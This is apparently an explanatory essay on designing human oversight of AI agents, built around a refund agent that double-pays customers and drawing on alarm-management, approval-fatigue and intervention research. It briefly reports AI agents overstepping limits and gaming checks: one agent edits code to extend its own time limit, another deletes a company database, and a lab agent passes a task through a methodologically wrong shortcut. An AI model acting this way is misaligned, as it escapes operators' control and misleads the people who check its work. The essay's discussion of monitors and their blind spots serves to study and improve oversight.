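The shop can test for overconfidence by having someone check a random 30 of the 300 decisions marked 99%. If the agent is calibrated, the check has about a 27% chance of finding at least one mistake. If 30 of the 300 are wrong, the chance is about 96%. Several mistakes in the sample would be a good reason to stop relying on the percentages.

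People don't always benefit from seeing how confident a system is. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, the automation's advice was marked as either somewhat or highly confident. People relied less on the less confident advice, as they should, but seeing the confidence level had no overall effect on their accuracy, speed or workload. This may be because people who distrust all low-confidence advice also reject some that is right. Low confidence is therefore more useful as a prompt to check the evidence than as a reason to reject the advice.

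The agent's stated confidence is also based only on what it has taken into account. In the 20 double payments, the agent had no record that the first request had gone through, so it could reasonably have been 99% certain that each customer had received the right amount and still have been wrong in all 20 cases.

### Showing the agent or showing the work

The case for showing operators the agent's own account is strongest before the agent acts. Its plan can show that it is about to refund kettles returned a year late, which a ledger can't. The account may also be the only evidence available when the work has no totals that should match, such as when a secretary agent declines meetings. People who see only the process can misjudge the automation controlling it. The 737 MAX pilots could tell that the nose was dropping but not what was pushing it down, and the operators in the Leningrad trial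 were slow to realise that the automatic controller had failed.

Records of the agent's work are worth showing because they don't depend on the agent's honesty or self-knowledge. A payment ledger is as reliable with GPT-6 Astra as with an older model whose reasoning is easier to monitor, and the operator can use it without understanding how either model thinks.

Few experiments bear directly on the choice. Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment, which compared showing participants the plant alone with showing them both the plant and the automation, comes closest. Participants who saw both did no better overall and were worse at detecting deviations. But the plant displays were not ecological, and the automation was not a language model. In the Delft air traffic experiment, every participant had an ecological display of the airspace, so the experiment couldn't compare that display with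 an account of the automation's reasons.

Information about the work may also change how people use an agent's reasons. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examined how the amount of information affects complacency. Wright's research suggests that showing people too much of an agent's reasoning can do harm, and that more information about the surroundings may offset some of that harm.

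Other air traffic researchers are trying to combine the approaches. *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control* (Berning, 2021) used ecological design to make the automation itself easier to understand. Westin, Borst and colleagues built and tested a transparent decision aid that suggests how to keep aircraft apart and is tailored to the individual controller. An experiment to separate the effects would need four groups, shown information about the work, the agent, both or neither. The group shown both is important because a second source of information could make people worse at using the first, as in the nuclear start-up.

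Until someone runs that experiment, the control-room results favour putting information about the agent inside the display of the work. The refund screen could do this by showing the outcome the agent expects, which belongs to the third level of the Army model. By mid-morning, the agent has settled 60 claims and expects the shop to have paid out $3,000, but the ledger shows $3,150. With the two figures side by side, the operator can see that the agent is mistaken about the money without reading its reasons or deciding whether they are faithful.

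## Alerts, approval requests and the operator's attention

Most people who run agents have other work to do and can't always be watching the figures, so the software has to notify them when something needs their attention. An alert warns that something looks wrong, usually while the agent keeps working. An approval request holds back one action until the operator allows or refuses it.

If the refund agent's operator ignores an alert, the shop may keep losing money. Ignoring an approval request keeps the agent waiting and leaves a customer without a refund, so a busy operator has a reason to click "approve" without reading it.

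### How many alerts are real

Software that raises alerts is a detector, and signal detection theory sorts a detector's results into four kinds:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless action | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 5 of them are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On an average day, the operator gets about 54 alerts, of which 4.5 are real (5 × 0.9) and about 50 are false alarms (995 × 0.05).

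This detector classifies 95% of actions correctly, yet about 92% of its alerts are false. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, so a small share of the harmless actions is still far more than a large share of the harmful ones. The imbalance gets worse as harmful actions become rarer:

| Harmful actions per 1,000 | Hits | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
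| 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 49.8 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 50.0 | 0.2% |

In the last row, a real alert comes about once every 11 days, after about 550 false ones. So if a developer improves the agent without changing the detector, each alert becomes less likely to be real.

Making the detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but increases misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for this trade-off. Claude Code's automatic check starts with a fast filter that errs towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests, this filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. The same model then re-examines the flagged actions, reasoning through each one before it decides. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%.

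On the day with 5 harmful actions, the fast filter alone would raise about 89 alerts, 5% of them real. Both stages together would raise about 8, half of them real, but they would miss a harmful action most days instead of every third day. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

Claude Code also keeps most false alarms from reaching the user. When the check blocks an action, the agent sees the refusal and looks for another way to do the task. Claude Code involves the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. This works when the agent has a safer option. For example, a refund agent can look up a payment instead of sending it again.

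### Limits from process control

Since Three Mile Island, where operators couldn't suppress the unimportant alarms, process industries have written down what an alarm is for and how many alarms one person can handle. In guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, an alarm indicates a problem that requires the operator to act. By that standard, a single timeout wouldn't justify an alarm if the refund agent's operator didn't need to act on it, but a gap between payments and claims would.

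The same guidance describes an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. ABB, which makes control systems, warns that operators with too many alarms may more or less ignore the whole system.

ABB credits two documents with changing how engineers design alarms. EEMUA 191 is a guideline that an association of industrial equipment users first published in 1999, and ISA-18.2 is a standard from 2009. Emerson, another maker of control systems, lists typical limits for one operator:

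| Measure | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | 1 to 2 | More than 3 |
| Average alarms in an hour | Fewer than 12 | More than 18 |
| Average alarms in a day | Fewer than 288 | More than 432 |
| Share of time in flood | Less than 1% | More than 5% |

The magazine Chemical Engineering reports that tables like this one take many of their figures directly from EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682. Published figures vary a little. ABB cites EEMUA 191 for a stricter limit of less than one alarm in ten minutes during steady operation, and for fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. EEMUA (2024) has since issued a fourth edition, and Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 are aligned with EEMUA 191. Anyone setting limits today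 should check them against the fourth edition.

Spread over an eight-hour day, the 54 alerts from the example come to about 1.1 every ten minutes. That is within Emerson's target, even though about 50 of them are false, so limiting the number of alerts doesn't make them worth answering. The limit is still useful when one person supervises several agents, because ten such agents would produce 11 alerts every ten minutes, a flood that lasts all day.

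Approval requests reach these levels sooner. If the shop's operator had to approve all 400 refunds in eight hours, a request would arrive every 72 seconds, or about eight every ten minutes. The comparison is rough, because approving a refund is usually less work than dealing with a plant alarm. But it suggests why a running total of payments, which the operator can read at a glance, works better here than a message about each payment.

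### People approve almost everything

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests, and later put the figure at 97%. It calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because if 5 in 1,000 requested actions were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5% of requests.

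A better test is to plant a harmful request and see who refuses it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

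Anthropic used these results to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people may take more care on their own projects. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automatic check still let 11% of the commands through.

Users examine some requests more closely than others. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Plans arrive less often and describe the work in terms the user cares about. But people may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the higher rate doesn't show that they catch more dangerous actions when reviewing plans.

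Many users have turned off some or all approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% had either turned off the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking.

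Operators can stop approving each action and still oversee the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with 750 sessions of experience auto-approved all of the agent's actions in over 40% of sessions, about twice the share among new users. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, each turn being one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

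The reasons people interrupted agents make this a little less reassuring. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People were mostly guiding the work, and the data can't show how many harmful actions they stopped or missed.

### Attention as a limited supply

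If people tire, asking them about more actions can make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a formula for the chance r that a reviewer catches a dangerous request after a load of ℓ requests:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

C, the reviewer's capacity, is the number of requests the reviewer can handle without making mistakes. Each request after that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous one by s, until the chance reaches a floor, r_min. Turan sets s to 0.02 and the floor to 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous request among the first 25, but has a 50% chance of catching one that comes 50th and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

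Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, one of which is harmful and equally likely to come at any point. A reviewer who sees all 100 has about a 56% chance of catching it. If a detector sends the reviewer only 25 actions, with a 90% chance that the harmful one is among them, the reviewer's chance rises to 90%. Sending too few would also be dangerous, because more harmful actions would go ahead unseen.

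This result follows from the assumed shape of the curve, because Turan simulated the reviewer and didn't measure how people tire. Anthropic's testers did get worse as requests piled up, but they caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on, whereas Turan's reviewer starts out perfect. If real people start that low, sending them fewer requests won't be enough.

An experiment with people from outside the software industry supports the same conclusion. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the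 participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Automatic check first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Excessive actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

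People who received fewer requests did not refuse more of the excessive actions. The standing rules protected least because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then usually approved the action when asked. These participants still felt about as much in control as the other groups.

A day of 18 actions is too short to reveal much fatigue, so the experiment doesn't refute Turan's argument. Yan also added some participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. Participants may have welcomed some of the extra actions, since nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

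How a designer reduces the number of requests probably matters as much as how many remain. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes sorting actions by risk, so that harmless ones go ahead, risky ones need approval and some are never allowed. It also recommends making mistakes recoverable, so that people don't have to catch every problem beforehand. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day and asks only about the irreversible ones would make eight requests a day. Small reversible losses would go unreviewed, and the shop would have to find them through its payment totals.

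### Staying attentive for weeks

People can also lose interest in a job that doesn't overload them. In 2025, specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, to discuss human oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that the specialists considered four things necessary for oversight to work: access to the relevant facts, the power to change the outcome, control over one's own behaviour, and the right intentions. Better displays mostly help with access to the facts, while intentions depend more on whether people find the work worth doing.

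In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that graded tests. The participants worked in four groups, two from computer science and two from psychology. Each participant had 20 minutes to check the points given to 82 answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless.

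The participants then discussed what they needed and drew paper designs for a better interface. They wanted a clear role, more insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to make, and contact with other people or the AI. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests because such buttons lead people to regrade everything. Others wanted to start with the AI's least certain grades. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny or creative answers.

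These ideas came from people who had done the job for 20 minutes, and nobody tested whether the designs would help them find more errors. A later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The 159 students used an AI learning assistant, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on how it had behaved. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

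The tutors found five conversations a week manageable, but they called the work boring, tiring and "like a chore", and mentioned it less and less in their meetings. They also couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before using them, so the assistant's instructions changed only once, in week 9.

That week, the researchers also added five features to the interface, which let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, receive feedback on their comments and message students. The filter let tutors concentrate on the conversations they found most interesting, and sharing gave them a sense of community. Most tutors' ratings of their own mastery went up. But they still doubted that their work made a difference, and the researchers concluded that an interface can't fix this when the overseers'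 comments don't visibly affect the system.

The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the new features from the effect of time. It also didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors found. It does suggest an easy improvement for the shop, which could show the operator what happened after each intervention, such as how much money a pause saved or what the developer changed.

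*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the overseer catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. It also recommends removing targets for the volume of work, which reward people for approving quickly. Planted errors might also help operators stay attentive. If a real problem comes only once every 11 days, one planted error a day would give the operator something to find. But operators may come to assume that a real problem is another test.

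### What an approval request should contain

Most approval requests in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A command can reveal very little about what it will do. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

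Even a complete description of an action may not be enough to judge whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has approved the auditor, and the file name looks harmless. But the agent built the file from the raw invoices, so the request breaks the user's rule, and nothing in the request shows this.

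Hossain and colleagues tested how much information people need to catch such cases. They divided 80 volunteers among four interfaces, and each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
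| Those details, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step only reorganised them, for example by stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. After statistical adjustment, its benefit was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point benefit to a 3.8-point harm. The step did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

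Half of the requests in this experiment were harmful, a far higher share than any working agent should produce. If only 5 of 1,000 actions were harmful, people using the best interface would, at the same rates, stop about 4 harmful actions and refuse 141 harmless ones. People who rarely see a harmful request would probably refuse fewer of both.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Most said they were more careful when an action would write or delete something or need extra privileges (77%), or when they hadn't expected it (64%). These are self-reports, but they suggest that a request should make risky or unexpected actions easy to spot.

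For the refund agent, a request to pay a customer again after a timeout might contain the following:

| Fact | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | Send $50 to this customer for this claim | Hossain and colleagues found fewer harmful approvals |
| The rule it might break | Never refund more than the customer paid | The same experiment, which added it together with the log |
| The combined effect with earlier steps | The customer may already have $50, so this could make $100 | The same experiment, with an uncertain benefit |
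| What nobody knows yet | The payment service hasn't confirmed the first payment | Part of the tested design, but with no separate test |
| Whether someone can undo it | The shop can try to reclaim the money | Salerno and colleagues recommend it, based on interviews and a survey |
| Why the agent is asking, and the choices | A payment error; check the ledger, pay or refuse | A working group on driverless cars in Langer and colleagues recommends it |

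The facts should come from the payment records and the software that runs the agent. In Hossain and colleagues' design, a separate program records the agent's actions and never relies on the agent's description of them. Each statement the program makes links to the events behind it, so the operator can check it. Operators need this because the program makes mistakes too. It missed or couldn't classify 11% of violations in a separate test, and nobody has tested whether people notice when its statements are wrong.

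An approval should cover only the action shown on the screen. If the amount or the recipient changes afterwards, the software should ask again. Salerno and colleagues add that the interface should let operators who refuse say whether they object to this particular payment or to the agent paying again after any timeout.

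## What an operator must know to stop, correct or take over

An operator who notices a problem can still make it worse. Suppose the refund agent asks the payment service to pay a customer, and the operator shuts the agent down before the confirmation arrives. The claim is still listed as unpaid, so a colleague pays it by hand. If the agent's request went through, the shutdown has led to another double payment.

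Operators need different information to deal with a fault than to notice one. At Halden, for example, ecological displays helped only before the first alarm. To intervene in an agent's run, an operator needs to know what the agent has already done, which of its actions people can undo, how soon it will do something they can't undo, what a stop would leave half-finished, and who has control.

### Stopping the refunds

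Suppose the operator notices the $1,000 gap late in the afternoon. The shop has accepted all 400 of the day's claims, and the agent has settled 390 of them, including the 20 it paid twice. The other ten are waiting, and the payment service hasn't yet responded to the agent's request to pay one of them.

| What the operator needs to know | At the shop | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent has done | Made 410 payments on 390 claims | The payment service's ledger |
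| What people can undo | Some of the 20 extra payments, if they haven't cleared | The status of each payment |
| Time until the next step that is hard to undo | About 72 seconds, at the agent's usual pace | The claims list |
| What a stop would leave half-finished | One payment with an unknown outcome | The payment service |
| Who has control | The agent can pay until someone blocks it | The agent's permissions |

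Some agents act too fast for an operator to intervene. In April 2026, an agent built on Claude deleted a company's database in nine seconds, according to press reports cited by UC Riverside (2026). The operator of the refund agent has more time. If the fault continues at the same rate, the shop would lose $25 on average to double payments on the remaining ten claims (10 × 5% × $50). But the operator doesn't yet know the cause, so they can't be sure the rate will hold, and a short pause would delay only ten customers.

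The operator also has to choose how to stop the agent. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, which examined 22 agent systems, asks whether an interrupted agent should abort an action in progress or finish its current step. Aborting could leave the shop without the answer to the last request. Letting the agent finish could be worse, because if the request times out, the agent may retry it as part of the same step. A better stop would block new payments but let the agent receive the answer to the request it has already sent. It would also let the agent keep checking claims so they are ready to pay when the block ends.

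The block has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. Data & Society describes a test of Sakana AI's research agent, the AI Scientist, in which experiments ran past a time limit and the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

Stopping is harder when one command does several things. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that bundling actions makes it less clear where someone could roll them back. If the refund agent had a single "settle claim" command that paid the customer, sent an email and closed the claim, stopping it halfway might leave the customer with the money but no explanation. The operator would need to see which of the three actions had happened.

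### What people can undo

Undoing an agent's work can mean restoring the agent's context and beliefs or reversing the changes it has made to its environment. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the two because they roll back differently. If the shop's operator restores the agent to a state saved before it paid a customer, the customer keeps the money but the agent loses its record of the payment, so it may pay again.

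*Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts actions by how far people can reverse their effects:

| Kind of action | What it means | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Software can put things back as they were | Marking a claim as settled |
| Compensatable | The effect lasts, but another action can offset it | Emailing a customer the wrong amount, then sending a correction |
| Irreversible | Nothing can restore the earlier state | Sending one customer's address to another |

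The paper counts a completed financial settlement as irreversible. The shop may still get its $1,000 back, but only through new actions that can fail, such as asking customers to return the money. Before a person rolls back a run, the paper's proposed interface shows which steps the software would restore and which effects it can't reverse. An "undo" button without that preview could give the operator a false sense of safety.

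Whether an action can be undone also depends on what has been prepared beforehand. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) divides agents' actions into five classes, and by default its software prompts a person before any action in the three that are hardest to undo. The software doesn't make backups or carry out the recovery, so an action labelled as recoverable can be undone only if there is a working backup. Undoing an action can also cause damage. If a colleague has corrected a customer's record since the agent changed it, restoring the old copy erases the correction. The organisation that runs the agent has to guard against this too.

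*Can You Undo It?* distinguishes reversibility from severity. The shop can't unsend an email with a spelling mistake, but the mistake hardly matters. The shop could restore a deleted order database from a backup, but it might lose a day's business in the meantime.

### Finding the 20 customers and recovering the money

The screen's claim-by-claim comparison will show the double payments. Counting payments would be less reliable, because the shop might properly refund a kettle and its postage separately. The comparison only works if every payment has a claim number, and it's too late to add one after the fault has appeared.

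*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, argues that people can reverse the consequences of a bad record only if the agent noted, when it acted, which decisions and effects followed from that record. The survey found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and rollback that covered outside effects such as payments was rarer still. In most of the systems, someone who discovered a bad record would have no definite list of decisions to repair.

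Suppose the shop has that list. It cancels five of the extra payments before they clear and asks the other 15 customers for the money, and 13 return it. The shop has recovered $900, which leaves a gap of $100 on the screen. If the manager writes off the rest, someone must record that decision. Otherwise the screen will show a gap every day, and the next double payment will be harder to notice.

The operator must also know who is correcting the mistake. If the agent and a colleague each reclaim $50 from the same customer, the customer ends up with no refund.

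### Handing control over and taking it back

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes an intervention from an emergency stop. People hesitate to use an emergency stop because it shuts the system down, and restarting may be slow and awkward. An intervention changes the system's behaviour for a limited time or a single case, and then normal running resumes.

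Herrmann's example is the automatic braking system in some lorries. When a car joins the motorway close in front of the lorry, the system may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers turn it off near slip roads and occasionally forget to turn it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system for a set time and signals when it is back on.

Resuming automatically would be a mistake for the refund agent because its fault is still there when the pause ends, unlike the slip road, which a lorry soon passes. The operator would do better to restart payments only after changing how the agent handles timeouts or arranging for a person to handle them.

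Herrmann ranks interventions by how much planning they demand. Applied to the shop, the six levels might look like this:

| Level | What the person does | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delays a decision | Hold one refund until the payment service answers |
| 2 | Changes one decision | Correct the amount of one refund |
| 3 | Changes the data or rules for one case | Mark a claim as possibly paid, so that the agent checks the ledger |
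| 4 | Experiments | Allow one payment longer to confirm, and see whether it does |
| 5 | Changes the rules for some future cases | Pass every claim with a payment error to a person until the developer repairs the agent |
| 6 | Influences several linked cases | Hold all claims on one order, where each amount depends on the others |

The fifth level suits the shop best. A person would handle about 20 claims a day and the agent could settle the rest. A complete takeover would be much harder. If a claim takes a person five minutes, one employee could settle 96 in an eight-hour day, less than a quarter of the usual number. An operator considering a takeover therefore needs to know how many claims are waiting and which customers have waited longest.

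Taking over also leaves the agent with outdated information. If the operator pays three claims by hand and then restarts the agent without recording those payments, the agent may pay the claims again. Herrmann argues that the interface should show who has control before, during and after an intervention, and that everyone the change affects should be able to see it. At the shop, that includes the colleague who answers customers' calls.

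The interface should also record each intervention and the reason for it. If operators keep making the same correction, such as handling 20 timeouts a day for a month, it's a sign the developer still needs to fix the system permanently.

Herrmann derived the six levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, but says no empirical study has yet established what such interfaces require. Experiments are difficult because people intervene in response to rare problems that researchers can't easily anticipate or reproduce.

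### Four ways of supervising an agent on live websites

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, studied preventing problems separately from correcting them. In a study with 48 participants on live websites, they compared four strategies for supervising an agent that operates a computer. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved.

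The choice of strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions people encountered than whether they could correct the ones they saw. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but when one occurred, those strategies did not improve people's success at intervening to the same degree. No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and the clearest context-dependent differences were in how much people trusted the agent.

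Preventing problems can greatly reduce the number left uncorrected, even if people get no better at correcting them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent takes 40 problematic actions in 100 runs and people correct half, leaving 20. If a plan-based strategy cuts the 40 to 20 and people still correct half, 10 remain. Planning might also remove the problems that are easiest to foresee and leave the harder ones for people to catch. People could then have become somewhat better at correction even if their success rate stayed about the same.

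A plan can't prevent every fault. An operator would probably approve "Check the claim, pay it, and try again if the payment fails" because it sounds reasonable.

Chen and colleagues also found that intervention depended on whether people could recognise, while the agent was working, that a risky moment called for human judgement, as well as on the controls they had. Someone may see an agent tick a box or submit a form without realising that there is anything to decide. The refund operator could likewise see "retrying payment" in the trace and take it for routine network trouble. The message "This customer may already have been paid" would make it clearer that the operator has a decision to make.

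People may otherwise wait for something to break before they check further. In the preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me*, participants often decided whether to keep checking based on whether the result visibly worked, and said that a failure could "snap" them back into active checking. A double payment that looks like a success wouldn't prompt them to check.

### What a biologist can see in a plot

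In fieldwork for Data & Society, Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh examined how experts recognise such moments. They observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary laboratory work.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly, then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and the agent passed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had worked.

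Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. Ryo checked the data with a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't follow this pattern, something went wrong before the labelling.

Like the balance display for a water tank, the plot shows a relation that should hold whatever method the agent uses. Biological work can therefore have useful constraints even though it has no ledger. But only someone who knows how flies walk can interpret this plot, and it doesn't catch every error. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame and still produce a plausible plot.

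Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components:

- Knowledge is understanding what the agent can do, how it fails and how its controls work.
- Observation is being able to see and interpret its actions, including the intermediate steps.
- Control is being able to direct the agent, for example by limiting its tools or requiring approval.
- Intervention is stepping in soon enough to fix a problem.

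Intervention depends on the other three. Passi and Singh say that the builders of the agents they observed put most of their effort into intervention, and sometimes control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. They also want organisations that use agents to specify who may halt a run, withdraw the agent's access, demand a rerun or contest a result.

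Controlling an agent through instructions written before the run also has drawbacks. The laboratory's researchers debated how much of the method to include in those instructions. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions, but detailed ones made the run more expensive. Writing detailed instructions also takes an expert's time, which reduces the benefit of delegating the work.

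The fieldwork shows in detail how experts recognise a fault, but provides less evidence about how they intervene during a run. The team was testing the agents, and mostly set them a task and examined the results afterwards. Passi and Singh also did not test whether people with all four components intervene more successfully.

### Out of the loop

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses touch with the work, and so is least prepared to step in when the machine fails. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris wrote about the related out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which people who go from doing a task to watching a machine do it lose awareness of the situation, making it harder for them to take over.

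An operator who is out of the loop may lack facts about the current run, such as which claims the agent has paid, and a good screen can supply those quickly. The operator may also have lost the skill to do the work, which no screen can restore in a few minutes. Pausing payments takes little skill, but taking over the claims requires someone who can still judge whether a scratched kettle qualifies for a refund.

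In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that supervising agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. They cite research linking prolonged use of AI to weaker skills, less critical thinking and reduced vigilance. They also cite early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and programmers' reports that they find it hard to stay engaged.

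If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, and developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce more output like that. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk they have not observed.

The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment, and its evidence supports concern more than the full claim. Lower brain connectivity during essay writing doesn't show that someone has become worse at supervising an agent. For coding agents, the paper relies partly on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, including Passi, but a single round of interviews can't show whether the developers' skills had declined. Anthropic's finding that experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users doesn't suggest a simple decline either, though frequent interruptions aren't proof of skill. A direct test would measure how well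 people step in before and after months of supervising agents, and compare them with people who had kept doing the work themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. They add that agents may be improving too quickly for people to adjust. These arguments give reason to doubt that adaptation will be enough, but they don't rule it out.

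Their proposed remedies include regular practice without AI, rotating people between tasks, and having people record their own decision before they see the agent's. The shop could combine regular practice with recording decisions first by having the operator judge ten claims a week before seeing the agent's decisions. At five minutes a claim, this would take 50 minutes a week. It would keep the operator familiar with the returns policy, and any disagreements would give the shop a reason to check the agent's judgement.
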